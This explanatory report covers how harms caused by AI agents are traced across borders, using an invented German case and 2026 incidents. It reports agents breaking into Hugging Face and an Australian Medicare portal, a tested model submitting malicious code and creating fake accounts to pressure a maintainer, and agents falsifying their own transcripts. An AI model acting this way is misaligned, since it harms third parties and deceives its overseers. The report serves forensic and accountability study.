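# Attributing harmful AI incidents across borders

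## What does it mean to attribute an AI incident, and what do borders change?

Attributing an AI incident means tracing a harm back to the AI system that caused it, and from there to a person or organisation that a court can hold to account. Computer-security investigators have long faced a similar problem when trying to find out who was behind a break-in. AI makes this harder because many systems now work as agents, which are language models connected to tools that let them browse websites, send messages and run programs. The person who gives an agent a goal may never look at the individual steps it takes. If one of those steps harms a stranger, the stranger can see the damage but usually doesn't know whose agent caused it.

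In an invented case, a firm in Singapore runs an agent to collect product images from the web. The agent calls a model that a US company trained and hosts on its own servers. A woman in Germany keeps a private online photo archive with a German storage company. The agent enters the archive, deletes it and sends her several messages. She has never heard of the firm in Singapore.

Similar deletions have been reported. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, mention an agent that deleted the emails of its user, Meta's alignment director, and a coding agent from Replit that deleted a live production database. Unlike the woman in Germany, the users in those cases were running the agents themselves, so they knew at once which one to blame.

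### The parties

The developer is the company or group that trained the model. The model host is the company that runs the model on its servers and handles calls to it. The deployer is whoever puts the system to use, including whoever holds the account that runs an agent. The victim is the person or organisation that suffers the harm. In *Who Owns This Agent?*, Chocron, Gressel and colleagues (2026) call the host a "vendor" and the deployer an "operator". They also add an authority, which is a police force, a platform's abuse team or another body that can question the host on the victim's behalf.

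One party often fills several of these roles. The US company in the invented case is both developer and model host. OpenAI was developer, host and deployer when its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Meta's alignment director was both deployer and victim of an agent. The developer and host can also be separate, as when inference providers such as OpenRouter and Fireworks AI serve open models that other companies trained.

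A role can also be hard to assign. An agent may act on a message from an outsider, and *Agents of Chaos* (2026) leaves open whether the agent's owner, the user who triggered the act or the deploying organisation is then responsible.

### The attribution chain

Attributing a cyber attack can mean identifying the machine it came from, the person who pressed the keys, or the party ultimately responsible. Lin (2016) draws this distinction in *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* and imagines an attack on a US Defense Department computer in San Francisco. The traffic comes from a computer in Arkansas that belongs to an 84-year-old woman. The man who hijacked it is in Greece, holds Chinese citizenship and belongs to a Russian crime group, whose head is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Investigators could trace the attack to Arkansas without identifying the man in Greece, and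 could identify him without settling whether to blame him, the crime group or a government.

For an AI incident the attribution chain has five steps:

1. Which system carried out the harmful act?
2. Which model did that system run on?
3. Which account made the calls to the model?
4. Which legal person, human or corporate, stands behind the account?
5. Is that person legally responsible for the harm?

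Evidence about the system starts on the victim's side, with the storage company's records of access times, commands and network addresses. Lin stresses that an address identifies a connection, not a user. It also does not show whether a program or a person was using the connection. Attribution gets much harder when many agents share a task. Interviewed for Farrar's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (2026), Jordi Weinstock of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center describes a person giving a job to one agent that distributes it across thousands of subagents, after which no human can easily reconstruct who decided what.

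Courts commonly test causation by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. Agents that can stand in for one another defeat that test. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a design for recording what groups of agents do, call this "attribution laundering" and propose a way to measure it. Let v(S) be the probability that removing the agents in group S would have averted the harm. Suppose either of two agents would have deleted the archive had the other not done so. Removing one changes nothing, so v is 0 for each alone; removing both saves the photos, so v is 1 for the pair. Their index is

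ρ = (v(all agents) − the sum of v for each agent alone) / v(all agents),

which here comes to 1: the group made the difference and no single member did. If the two agents had worked in sequence, so that removing either would have saved the archive, ρ would be (1 − 2)/1 = −1. Nobody has calibrated the index yet, and computing it means re-running the agents from exact records, which may be impossible when a host changes its model without notice.

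Evidence about the model can come from hidden signals in its output or from patterns in its answers. It mainly helps investigators identify which companies to ask for information. In *How to Count AIs*, Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) tell a story in which the logs of an illegal network intrusion record an agent identifying itself as a particular build of Anthropic's Claude. They point out that it would be naive to conclude that Anthropic ordered the intrusion, since a user's mistake or misdeed is more likely. The name in the log might also be false.

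Investigators can look for the account in the host's session logs, which record what went into and came out of the model, when, and for which customer. They can look for the legal person behind the account in contracts, payment records and company registers, but the name they find may be the wrong one. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which describes China's national identity system for agents, notes that a straw man is a definite legal person but not the one who is really responsible. Some systems may have nobody behind them to find, such as an agent that keeps running after its makers have lost control of it.

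Investigators can take the steps in any order. A payment record or a confession might lead them to the firm in Singapore before anyone has identified the model its agent used. But they cannot treat the answer to one question as the answer to another. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) applies the same rule to cyber operations between states, where evidence about whose system acted does not establish who deployed it, and neither establishes who gave the command.

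Even when an incident can be fully traced, it can be unclear who is responsible. New York City launched a chatbot called MyCity to advise people starting businesses. Farrar recounts that it told employers they could lawfully take a cut of their workers' tips. Everyone knew the chatbot was the city's, but journalists and watchdogs were unsure who was legally responsible for the errors, since nobody at City Hall had written the answers.

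*Who is liable when agentic AI causes loss*, in the Solicitors Journal, explains that in most jurisdictions only a legal person can be liable, so a claim for harm caused by an AI agent must be brought against a human being or an organisation. In California, section 1714.46 of the Civil Code, in force since January 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system from pleading that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant may still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable or argue that someone else was at fault. It is unclear whether the section covers a company that only hosts another developer's model, because hosting may not count as use.

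According to Srinivasan (2026), the Californian rule assumes a clear division between developer, deployer and user that autonomous agents do not always fit. Srinivasan reports a similar gap in the EU's AI Act, which places duties on providers and deployers. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the remaining gaps in liability mainly concern developers. So the woman in Germany could learn exactly what happened and still face a dispute over whether the firm, the US company or both owe her anything.

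### How much proof is enough

An investigator can use evidence that no court would accept as proof. In Lin's example, a string of text in malware matches the dating-site username of a computer scientist who says he lives in Greece. The match would not be enough to convict him, but it is a good reason to investigate him next. German prosecutors likewise need only concrete indications of an offence to open an investigation.

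A civil claim demands more, and how much more depends on the court. English, Singaporean and American civil courts generally ask whether a fact is more likely than not. In Germany, section 286 of the Code of Civil Procedure leaves the judge free to assess the evidence, according to the European e-Justice Portal. But a fact counts as proven only when the judge is personally and fully convinced of it, according to Cross Channel Lawyers' *Standard of Proof in German Civil Litigation*. Suppose the evidence makes it 70% likely that the Singapore firm's agent deleted the archive. That would formally be enough in Singapore but not in Germany, though the difference in practice may be smaller than the stated standards suggest.

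It also matters who bears the burden of proof. According to the e-Justice Portal, German law requires a manufacturer to prove that it met its duties on organisation, instructions, monitoring and hazard prevention. It is much less clear whether a firm that only runs an AI agent would bear a similar burden.

A criminal court must be even more certain. Courts in the United States and Singapore convict only when the evidence leaves no reasonable doubt, and a German court must be convinced of guilt and give the accused the benefit of any remaining doubt. Prosecutors also have to prove things that a civil claimant may not, such as intent. In Germany, deleting someone's data is a crime only if the person acted intentionally, which can include knowingly accepting the risk, whereas carelessness may be enough for a civil claim. The same log could therefore help the woman win damages but leave a prosecutor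 without a case, because it records what the agent did, not what anyone at the firm expected it to do.

Sardianos and colleagues want the deployer to record, before the system starts work, how much its logs will be able to prove. On their scale, a plausible story pieced together from a log supports only a hypothesis. A sealed log, with proof that nobody altered it or left entries out, supports a description of what the log recorded. A claim about cause also needs replays with the suspected step removed. Naming a responsible party needs all of this, confirmed by independent recorders controlled by different organisations. These engineering tiers don't bind courts. They are meant to stop investigators from naming a culprit based on log data that is plentiful and easy to collect, a practice that Sardianos and colleagues think leads to confident mistakes.

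Applied strictly, the scale would rule out naming anyone in most present-day incidents, because a system without sealed logging stays in the bottom tier. That seems too pessimistic for a case with one agent and one deployer. Chocron and colleagues hold that existing methods, in which investigators combine platform records, server logs, financial records and legal orders, are good enough for individual incidents, but that each case takes a lot of work. A storage company, a model host and a bank are also independent recorders of a sort. If their records agree, they could reasonably convince a judge without a replay. The stricter view is more convincing where thousands of agents acted and the suspects wrote all the logs.

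### What a border changes

A border changes who can force someone to hand over evidence. Lin observes that traffic and intrusions cross borders freely, but the legal authority to gather information does not. In his example, if a computer is in Arkansas, American investigators can subpoena the internet provider for the subscriber's name and then go to her home with a search warrant. If the computer is in Brazil, they may need Brazil's permission to examine it.

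In the invented case, the victim and the harm are in Germany, so the German authorities have the motive to investigate. The session logs are in the United States, and the firm, its staff and its money are in Singapore. Singapore's police have a local company to question but no local victim. American prosecutors have no local victim or suspect, only a company with useful records. Germany may have to ask both countries for help, one after the other, because it can't ask Singapore about the firm until it learns that the firm exists.

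Even if a claimant wins in a German court against a firm with no property in Germany, the judgment is worth little until a court elsewhere agrees to enforce it. Arbel and colleagues describe practical limits to holding humans liable for their AI agents, including principals who are outside the court's jurisdiction or have no money to pay.

Evidence collected in one country may also have to be used in another. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) requires findings that can withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contract dispute, which means documenting who held the data. A German judge, for example, may have to decide what a log proves months after an engineer in the United States pulled it for internal debugging. The order of events can also be disputed, because separate systems keep inconsistent clocks. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) includes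 this among its technical problems and treats the handling of agents that work across several jurisdictions as an open legal and technical question.

Other industries have settled such matters in advance. Reid and colleagues cite a flight from Sydney to Singapore, which involves two national regulators and two air traffic control systems but is routine because an international body sets common rules. No comparable body sets such rules for an AI agent that strays from a Singaporean firm's task into a German photo archive.

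On the first day, the evidence is divided in part between what a victim can see and what a model host can see. Chocron and colleagues formalise this split.

| Who | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The woman, Germany | The missing archive; the messages, their times and the sender's address | Whether a person or a program did it, and for whom |
| The storage company, Germany | The access to her archive, the deletion commands and the network addresses they came from | Which model, if any, produced the commands, and whose account it ran under |
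| The German police | Her complaint and whatever the storage company hands over | The records in the United States and Singapore |
| The US company, as developer and model host | The text that went into and came out of its model, with times and the customer's account | Whether the commands took effect, and which of its many sessions matters |
| The firm in Singapore | Its instructions to the agent, the images it received and any logs it chose to keep | The woman's loss, unless someone checks those logs or she finds a way to complain |

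## How were the agent incidents of 2026 traced to their source?

In the spring and summer of 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, left thousands of messages on an old German-language wiki, and tried to slip malicious code into a stranger's software project. In some cases, the organisation running the agents recognised its own activity. In others, outside researchers found traces of the agents on websites whose records happen to be public. In the published accounts, police were never the first to identify who was running the agents.

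### Hugging Face

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. In mid-July it discovered an intruder in its production systems after an AI tool that sorts its security alerts flagged a suspicious combination. Staff then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Within hours they had a timeline and a list of the credentials the intruder had touched.

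Hugging Face still did not know who the intruder was when it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July. The company attributed the intrusion to an autonomous agent system but did not know which model was behind it. It could have been a hosted model whose safeguards someone had defeated, or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The company reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Even with expert staff and a detailed log, it had completed only the first step of the attribution chain.

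The agents were OpenAI's and had been taking cybersecurity tests inside the company. Their attack ran from 9 to 13 July. In its technical report, OpenAI describes how it traced the attack to them. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. On 19 July a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's internal systems, but nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI's investigators then found an account on another company's storage service where the agents had been keeping files, some of which contained Hugging Face credentials.

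On 20 July OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the break-in on its own systems. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed these events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, and concludes that OpenAI learned from this reply that it was responsible. Hugging Face had also found the same storage account in its investigation, along with the network name of an OpenAI server. OpenAI went public on 21 July, eight days after the attack ended.

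Some of the credentials that the agents collected had been exposed on the internet, where a second intruder could also have found them. In its report, OpenAI therefore treats the matching credentials as making it *possible*, but not certain, that the two companies were looking at the same incident. The storage account and the server name made this much more likely, and OpenAI could check the rest against its own records.

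The server name was a clue to the culprit, and Hugging Face apparently had it in its own evidence. It is unclear from the published accounts when its staff noticed the name. It would have been easy to miss among thousands of events. It was also ambiguous, since an outsider might have broken into OpenAI and used its server to attack others.

OpenAI had earlier chances to catch the problem. On 27 June an alert led its staff to the same series of tests, and they decided the run didn't need to stop. On 5 July they found that someone had gained administrator-level access to an internal server, and they took the server offline. The tests resumed two days later. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, it could have responded faster to some of these early signals.

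OpenAI then asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study what the agents had done. METR (2026) counts roughly 1,200 agents in contact with one another, 700 of which took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The review was a real outside check but a narrow one, because OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at events between 7 and 13 July, according to Fortune (2026).

Hugging Face's complaint to law enforcement seems to have played no part in tracing the breach. After OpenAI's announcement, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed OpenAI had meant no harm. It was unclear whether his company would withdraw the complaint, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

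### The German-language wiki

People had edited DseWiki, a 25-year-old wiki, only about 20 times in the past decade when AI agents began posting there on 24 May 2026. The agents shared links and answers for web-research tasks, and their activity jumped on 16 June. By 19 June, an administrator was deleting their pages. The administrator could do this without knowing who wrote them, and the public heard nothing about the activity for another eleven weeks.

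On 4 September, Von Arx, Slade Byrd and colleagues (2026), in *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*, described about 18,000 posts on a wiki and gave reasons to think that OpenAI's agents had written them. The agents identified themselves as OpenAI's. The wiki also publishes its visitors' network addresses, and addresses related to OpenAI first appeared on 21 June. The agents stopped posting the next day, apart from a few edits on 1 and 2 July. On 26 June, the site was visited from 33 OpenAI-related addresses. The researchers infer that OpenAI employees had discovered the posts and shut the agents down.

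The self-identification is weak evidence, since anyone can write on a wiki that they come from OpenAI. The agents' connections didn't help much either, because they came from the anonymity network Tor and from the cloud providers AWS and DigitalOcean, whose addresses any customer can use.

The visits are more convincing. To fake them, an outsider would have needed access to OpenAI's network, or at least to addresses that investigators associate with it. It is also unlikely that the employees were reading about another company's agents, because nobody had publicly reported the posts in June and the agents fell silent the day after OpenAI's staff first looked.

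OpenAI later confirmed publicly that the agents were its own. If the researchers are right about who the visitors were, it had said nothing about them for at least 75 days after the first visit. The final reports on the Hugging Face attack, published during that time on 26 August, don't explicitly mention the wiki. The researchers believe that a separate group of agents made the wiki posts, so the reviewers would have missed them because their review covered only one week in July. Fortune (2026) reported that the discovery revived questions about that review, for which OpenAI had set the terms and given the reviewers only a few days in its offices.

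Borders made no difference to this investigation because anyone could read the wiki's page histories and visitor logs. The researchers needed no court order or help from a foreign authority, even though the wiki's servers appear to be Austrian, most of its human users seem to have been German, and the agents belonged to a Californian company.

Those records are incomplete. DseWiki keeps old versions only of edits longer than 64 characters, and another wiki that the agents used has a threshold of 100, so a few deleted pages are permanently lost. OpenAI holds the agents' reasoning, which could show what they were trying to do. Researchers also found at least ten more sites that the agents had used to communicate, according to iTnews' *OpenAI rogue agent activity wider-ranging than disclosed*.

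### Urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt

Agents also sent large numbers of requests through two other public services, which recorded a different part of the agents' work. Urlquery.net is a security service that opens web addresses that people submit and publishes a report on each. Arquivo.pt is a Portuguese web archive that saves pages on request.

The research group Transluce examined the urlquery.net records first. In *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026) trace the activity to 6 March 2026, with weaker evidence from November 2025. They found that agents had tried to break into three sources of public data: a digital library at the University of New Mexico, the statistics site Data USA, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the attempts appears to have succeeded.

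The researchers linked the attempts on Data USA and the Australian institute to OpenAI through the DseWiki agents, which OpenAI had already confirmed were its own. Those agents had sought the same data with similar tactics in the same weeks. Thousands of similar requests on urlquery.net also stopped on the day the wiki posts stopped. The researchers did not claim the same direct link for the attempt on the New Mexico library.

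The Arquivo.pt records contained a more direct clue to the agents' source. *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) describes more than 200,000 requests that agents sent to a US Department of Education website on 17 June. More than 10,000 of them carried a tag beginning with "oai". Of these tagged requests, 99.6% used the search fields needed for one question in DeepSearchQA, a public benchmark from Google. The question asks which of four southern states had the most school counsellors relative to the number of students reported as victims of race-related harassment or bullying.

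The benchmark match suggests that the agents flooded the education website with such peculiar requests because they were probably looking for the answer to a test question. It doesn't show who was testing them, because Google has published the benchmark and any company can use it. Only the three-letter tag suggests a company, and anyone could have added it. The tag is still good evidence, mainly because a forger would have had to add it to thousands of requests in June, before the public knew there was anything to investigate, and it's hard to see what they would have gained.

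Cable and colleagues were more cautious about Library and Archives Canada. On 28 May and 9 June, Arquivo.pt recorded 899 requests to the library's collection search, apparently from agents looking for divorce records from 1905 to 1911. Thirteen of the requests contained attempted attacks. The choice of archive, the obscure subject and the probing for weaknesses all resembled activity that the researchers had attributed to OpenAI, but they did not confidently attribute these requests to the company. Their caution seems right, because several companies train agents to look up obscure facts, and agents with similar tasks and tools may well behave alike.

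A forensics company, Asymmetric Security, then spent 48 hours analysing the public data and counted 55 organisations whose websites the agents had targeted between March and September, including the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the Mayo Clinic and the FBI's crime statistics site. Smalley (2026), in *OpenAI software attempted to secretly scrape data from dozens of prominent websites*, reports that most of the data was public and that no outside expert had confirmed the findings at the time. OpenAI said it was investigating and that much of the activity was routine research tasks.

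The figure of 55 comes only from surviving records. Majid, Sosnoski and colleagues (2026) report in *Rogue Agents Investigation* that some of the agents' methods erased records or made them inaccessible. The investigators therefore could not rule out that the agents had reached sensitive data, and some targets may have left no public trace.

### The Medicare statistics portal

Services Australia, the agency responsible for the public health insurance scheme Medicare, did not know that an agent had broken into its statistics portal until OpenAI told it. OpenAI discovered the breach only when, after the Hugging Face attack, it reviewed what Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) describes as "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The breach occurred in a run where an internal agent had the harmless task of researching medical spending.

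The Information Age timeline draws on emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026) adds further dates from reporting by the Guardian. Together they give this sequence, in Australian eastern time:

| Date in Australia | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June, about 4–5 am | The agent breaks into the portal and retrieves public and non-public data | 0 |
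| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has documented the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September, 2.42 am | OpenAI emails a Services Australia inbox meant for security tip-offs from the public | 83 |
| 11 September, 2.12 pm | Staff find the email in a daily check | 84 |
| 14 September | Staff begin testing whether the weakness is real | 87 |
| 15 September | They confirm it, and the agency notifies the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cybersecurity agency | 88 |
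| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator have been told | 92 |
| 22 September | Services Australia first asks OpenAI for details | 95 |
| 24 September | The government announces the breach | 97 |

Some sources date the breach to 18 June, which is also correct, because early morning on 19 June in eastern Australia was late morning on 18 June in California. OpenAI likewise sent its email on 9 September, Californian time. Bot Mutiny counts 84 days from 18 June to 10 September, but that combines an American date with an Australian one, and the true interval is just under 83 days. The announcement also has two dates, because Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made it in New York, where it was still 23 September.

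OpenAI was responsible for most of the delay. It took up to 54 days to find the breach, which may be understandable given the number of runs it had to search. It then waited at least 29 more days to tell Australia. OpenAI says it wanted to finish its investigation and give the agencies a detailed account, but concedes that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. The company apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September, and its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before Australian lawmakers on 6 October. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI sorry for Australia hack, wants to rebuild trust* (2026), the company conceded that it had botched its handling of the incident.

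The Australian side accounts for the remaining 14 days. Services Australia took about a day and a half to open the email, then left the testing until after a weekend. It waited twelve days to ask OpenAI for details, although the email had offered a briefing and supporting evidence. OpenAI is also partly to blame for this delay, because it reported an intrusion into a government system as a "security vulnerability" and sent the report to an address where staff expected tips from the public.

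Services Australia confirmed that the weakness existed, but the published evidence of who exploited it is mainly OpenAI's admission. A company has little reason to confess falsely to hacking a government. OpenAI's statements about how little damage it did deserve more scrutiny, including the statement in the email that its review had found no evidence of access to patient-level records.

Outside researchers came close to discovering the breach independently. Transluce published its urlquery.net findings, including the attempt on the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, on the day of Albanese's announcement. Cable and colleagues think the incident they found probably overlaps with the one he described. But the attempt they found dates from 20 and 21 June, after the agent had entered the Medicare portal, and they saw no sign that it worked. From the public records alone, they would not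 have known about the Medicare breach. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* that OpenAI's apology eventually covered four agencies. The episode has strengthened the government's case for AI safety legislation in 2027.

### The UK AI Security Institute's test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models before and after companies release them. In July 2026 it asked agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated computer network. Some attacked real people and organisations instead.

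On 28 July, AISI's own security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering what the agents were doing, according to its *Incident Report*, and published its findings a week later. Of 122 runs with several models, ten had involved unsanctioned action on the live internet. Nine of those were among the 43 runs of Claude Mythos 5, a model from the US company Anthropic. Muncaster (2026) reported in *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* that an OpenAI model was also involved.

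In the worst incident, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. To the maintainer, the accounts would have looked like several people interested in the project. AISI had set up the run and held the records, so it didn't have to trace the accounts back to the model.

Here, unlike in the OpenAI cases, the developer and the deployer were different organisations in different countries. Both published reports on 23 October, and the reports agree that AISI was responsible for a test environment that failed to contain the model, and Anthropic for a model that did things it should not have done even when it had the opportunity.

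AISI had already addressed its own role in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), dated 1 October. It explained there that it had given the agents internet access so that they would have the tools of a real attacker. It has since tightened that access and started monitoring tests in real time. In its October report, AISI (2026) accepts responsibility for the test environment, which it says must prevent harm whether or not a model behaves as expected, and examines the model's conduct as a separate failure.

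Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that AISI had deliberately enabled internet access for the test and that the safeguards Anthropic builds into its general-release models were switched off. Anthropic does not use these conditions to excuse the model. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), published in August, it had attributed this incident and three earlier ones to poor operational security and two faults in its models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task.

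In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) re-ran the situation in simulated form for AISI to test whether the model could be defended on the grounds that it took the maintainer for part of the simulation. Mythos 5 often did reason that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that an attack would harm real people. The researchers found similar results in models from other companies, so the problem isn't limited to Anthropic's models.

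The two organisations agree surprisingly closely, perhaps partly because AISI found no real-world harm and nobody sought compensation. If the code had done damage, a court might have had to decide how much of the loss came from the internet access and how much from the model. Neither report includes such a division, which would be difficult to make because the attack needed both.

### How strong were the clues?

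The easiest clues to forge were the ones that named a company, such as the agents' introductions on the wiki and the "oai" tags. This hardly mattered in 2026, because nobody had a reason to plant such clues before the investigations began. They will be less reliable from now on, because anyone who wants to make an incident look like OpenAI's doing knows what to imitate, and companies that want to stay anonymous know to remove these clues.

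Shared targets and timing are harder to fake, but they can mislead honest investigators. They link one group of agents to another, so they identify a company only if one of the groups has already been traced to it. Transluce's case on the Australian institute would have been considerably weaker if OpenAI had not confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

The strongest evidence available to anyone outside the company came from matching records that separate organisations had kept for their own purposes. Hugging Face and OpenAI had each found the same storage account before they compared their findings. But such a comparison requires the two sides to talk, and in July they did so almost by accident, when OpenAI reported some stolen credentials to Hugging Face, thinking it was doing a favour.

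The outside researchers also depended on luck, because some of the agents happened to use DseWiki, urlquery.net and Arquivo.pt, which publish their records for reasons unrelated to AI agents. The same agents could have used services that publish nothing. Cable and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out successful attacks through private scans, which urlquery.net doesn't make public.

Other facts could come only from the developer. Only OpenAI could establish that two of its models were involved in the Hugging Face attack and that one of them, an unreleased research model, carried out most of it. Outsiders could not have compared the attack with that model's usual behaviour, because only a few OpenAI staff had ever used it. Without OpenAI's review of past runs, Australia might still not know about the Medicare portal incident.

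Developers' searches can miss incidents too. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests, found three break-ins by its models, and announced them on 30 July. It then discovered that the scan had left out some transcripts, which contained a fourth break-in from January. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Outsiders would have to take that result largely on trust.

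The transcripts may also be wrong. Redwood Research found that in about 7% of the transcripts it examined from the Hugging Face attack, agents had falsified some passages so that the record showed a different command from the one they had run. The changes it found were all small, and they don't cast doubt on OpenAI's role. But even a small change could matter a great deal in a dispute over damages that depends on a single command.

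### What the OpenAI cases left out

In the cases that investigators traced to OpenAI, the company was both the developer and the deployer. Once the evidence led to OpenAI, nobody had to find out which customer's account had made the calls and who was behind it, or persuade the company to hand over a customer's private data. OpenAI was investigating itself, with full access to its records and a reputation to protect. The AISI test had a separate deployer, but that deployer was a public body that caught its own agents and reported them within a week.

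The woman in Germany can't count on any of this. With her storage company's records, she is at best in the same position as Hugging Face on 16 July. The US company has no stolen credentials to return and perhaps no alert to investigate. If it searched its session logs, it would trace the activity to a customer's account rather than to its own staff. The firm in Singapore could identify itself with one email, but it has little to gain from checking what its agent did.

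## Can watermarks and content credentials show where an output came from?

The woman in Germany still has the messages the agent sent her. A watermark is a hidden signal that software puts into text, images or sound as a model generates them. If the model's developer watermarked the messages, a detector could connect them with that developer's model without a confession from anyone in Singapore. Content credentials are signed metadata attached to a file. Both can help identify the model, which is the second step of the attribution chain, but the versions the big developers now use don't identify the account.

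### Hiding a signal in word choices

Much of the research on text watermarks starts from the "green list" scheme that Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023). A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words; 200 tokens make about 150 English words. Before each token, the model gives every entry in its vocabulary a score, and software then draws one at random, favouring high scores. The scheme changes the procedure as follows:

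1. A random-number generator takes a secret key and the token or tokens just written, and colours a fixed share γ of the vocabulary green.
2. The software adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
3. It draws the next token using the new scores.
4. It makes a fresh green list for the token after that, because the preceding text has changed.

A bonus of δ = 2 multiplies a green token's odds by e², or about 7.4. If a model would otherwise write "photos" or "pictures" with equal probability, and only "photos" is green, it will now write "photos" 88% of the time. The signal builds up only where the model has more than one plausible word to choose from. Where only one word will do, the bonus makes almost no difference, and a red token that had a 99.9% probability still appears more than 99% of the time.

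Someone with the key can rebuild the green list at each position and count the green tokens. They don't need the model to do this, as *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) points out. If the text has T tokens and G of them are green, the test statistic is

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)),

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds what chance would produce.

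If γ = 0.25, an unmarked message of 200 tokens should contain about 50 green ones. If the detector counts 90, z is 40/6.12, or about 6.5, and the odds of getting so many by chance are about one in 1.5 billion. A message of 25 tokens with 11 green ones has nearly the same share, but its z is only 4.75/2.17, or about 2.2, and roughly one unmarked message in 34 would score as high. If the agent wrote the woman only a couple of short sentences, the watermark may prove nothing.

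Those odds come from an exact count of the possibilities. Many detectors use the bell curve instead, which would give one in 30 billion for the long message and one in 71 for the short one, making the evidence look stronger than it is. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) notes that the bell-curve test is meant for large samples, and *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) warns that it leads to more false positives than expected. An expert witness for the developer would probably raise these problems in court.

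Pooling the woman's messages would strengthen the evidence. Eight messages of 25 tokens with 11 green tokens each make 88 out of 200, for a z of 6.2. But pooling assumes that all eight have the same author, which is part of what she wants to prove. She also can't test the messages one by one and present only the best result, because among ten unmarked messages of that length, there is a 26% chance that at least one contains 11 or more green tokens.

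A developer can also make the signal stronger. Kirchenbauer and colleagues got an average z-score above 5 from as few as 35 tokens by having the software compare several continuations and keep the best-scoring one. A strong signal makes the text worse, because the software pushes the model towards words it would not otherwise have chosen.

### SynthID and its relatives

Google DeepMind designed SynthID-Text, which it described in *Nature* in 2024, to avoid that drawback. It leaves the model's scores alone and changes only the source of the randomness. The software draws a set of candidate tokens from the model's own probabilities and enters them in a knockout tournament. In each round, the key and the last few tokens of the text determine whether a candidate gets a 0 or a 1. A 1 beats a 0, and a coin toss settles ties. The winner goes into the text. A detector with the key can recalculate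 the zeros and ones for every token in a passage. Their average is about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text.

Claude uses a version of this method, according to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026). Anthropic's detector estimates how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text. It can't show that a human or another company's model wrote the text, because every developer has its own key. The signal is weak in factual passages, where few word choices would be correct, and in text that Claude only proofread.

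OpenAI developed its own method, textGrain, and has published some test results. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*, reports that the company set its detector to a target false positive rate of 1%. The detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (about 150 words) on psychology and about 95% of 400-token passages, but did substantially worse on mathematics.

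### Could a watermark identify the account?

A developer could give each customer a separate watermark key, so that a match would point to the account as well as the model. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) presents such a scheme, which traces long excerpts to individual users. It needs more text than a single shared key would, because a detector that tries many keys has more chances of a false match.

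The green-list example gives a rough idea of how much more text is needed. Assume that 45% of the tokens are green, as in the 200-token message, and that the investigator will accept a 1% overall risk of a false match. With a single key for the whole company, roughly 35 tokens would be enough. If the developer used 20 keys to tell 20 models apart, it would take about 60. Identifying one account out of a million would take about 170, the length of a long paragraph.

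The main obstacle is therefore the companies' decision not to identify users, rather than length. Anthropic states that nothing in its watermark or key could reveal a user, an organisation or a chat. OpenAI's detector likewise reports only whether it found an OpenAI watermark. There are good reasons for this, since a watermark tied to an account would let anyone with the keys identify an anonymous critic who had used a chatbot to polish a complaint. But it also means that even a perfect match on the woman's messages would identify only the US company.

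### Content credentials

Had the agent sent her an image file, she could have checked it for content credentials. The common standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA, whose members include camera makers and AI companies. It works through a chain of signatures:

1. The software that creates a file writes a record of how it did so, for example that an AI model generated the image.
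2. It calculates a hash of the content, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the image, and adds the hash to the record.
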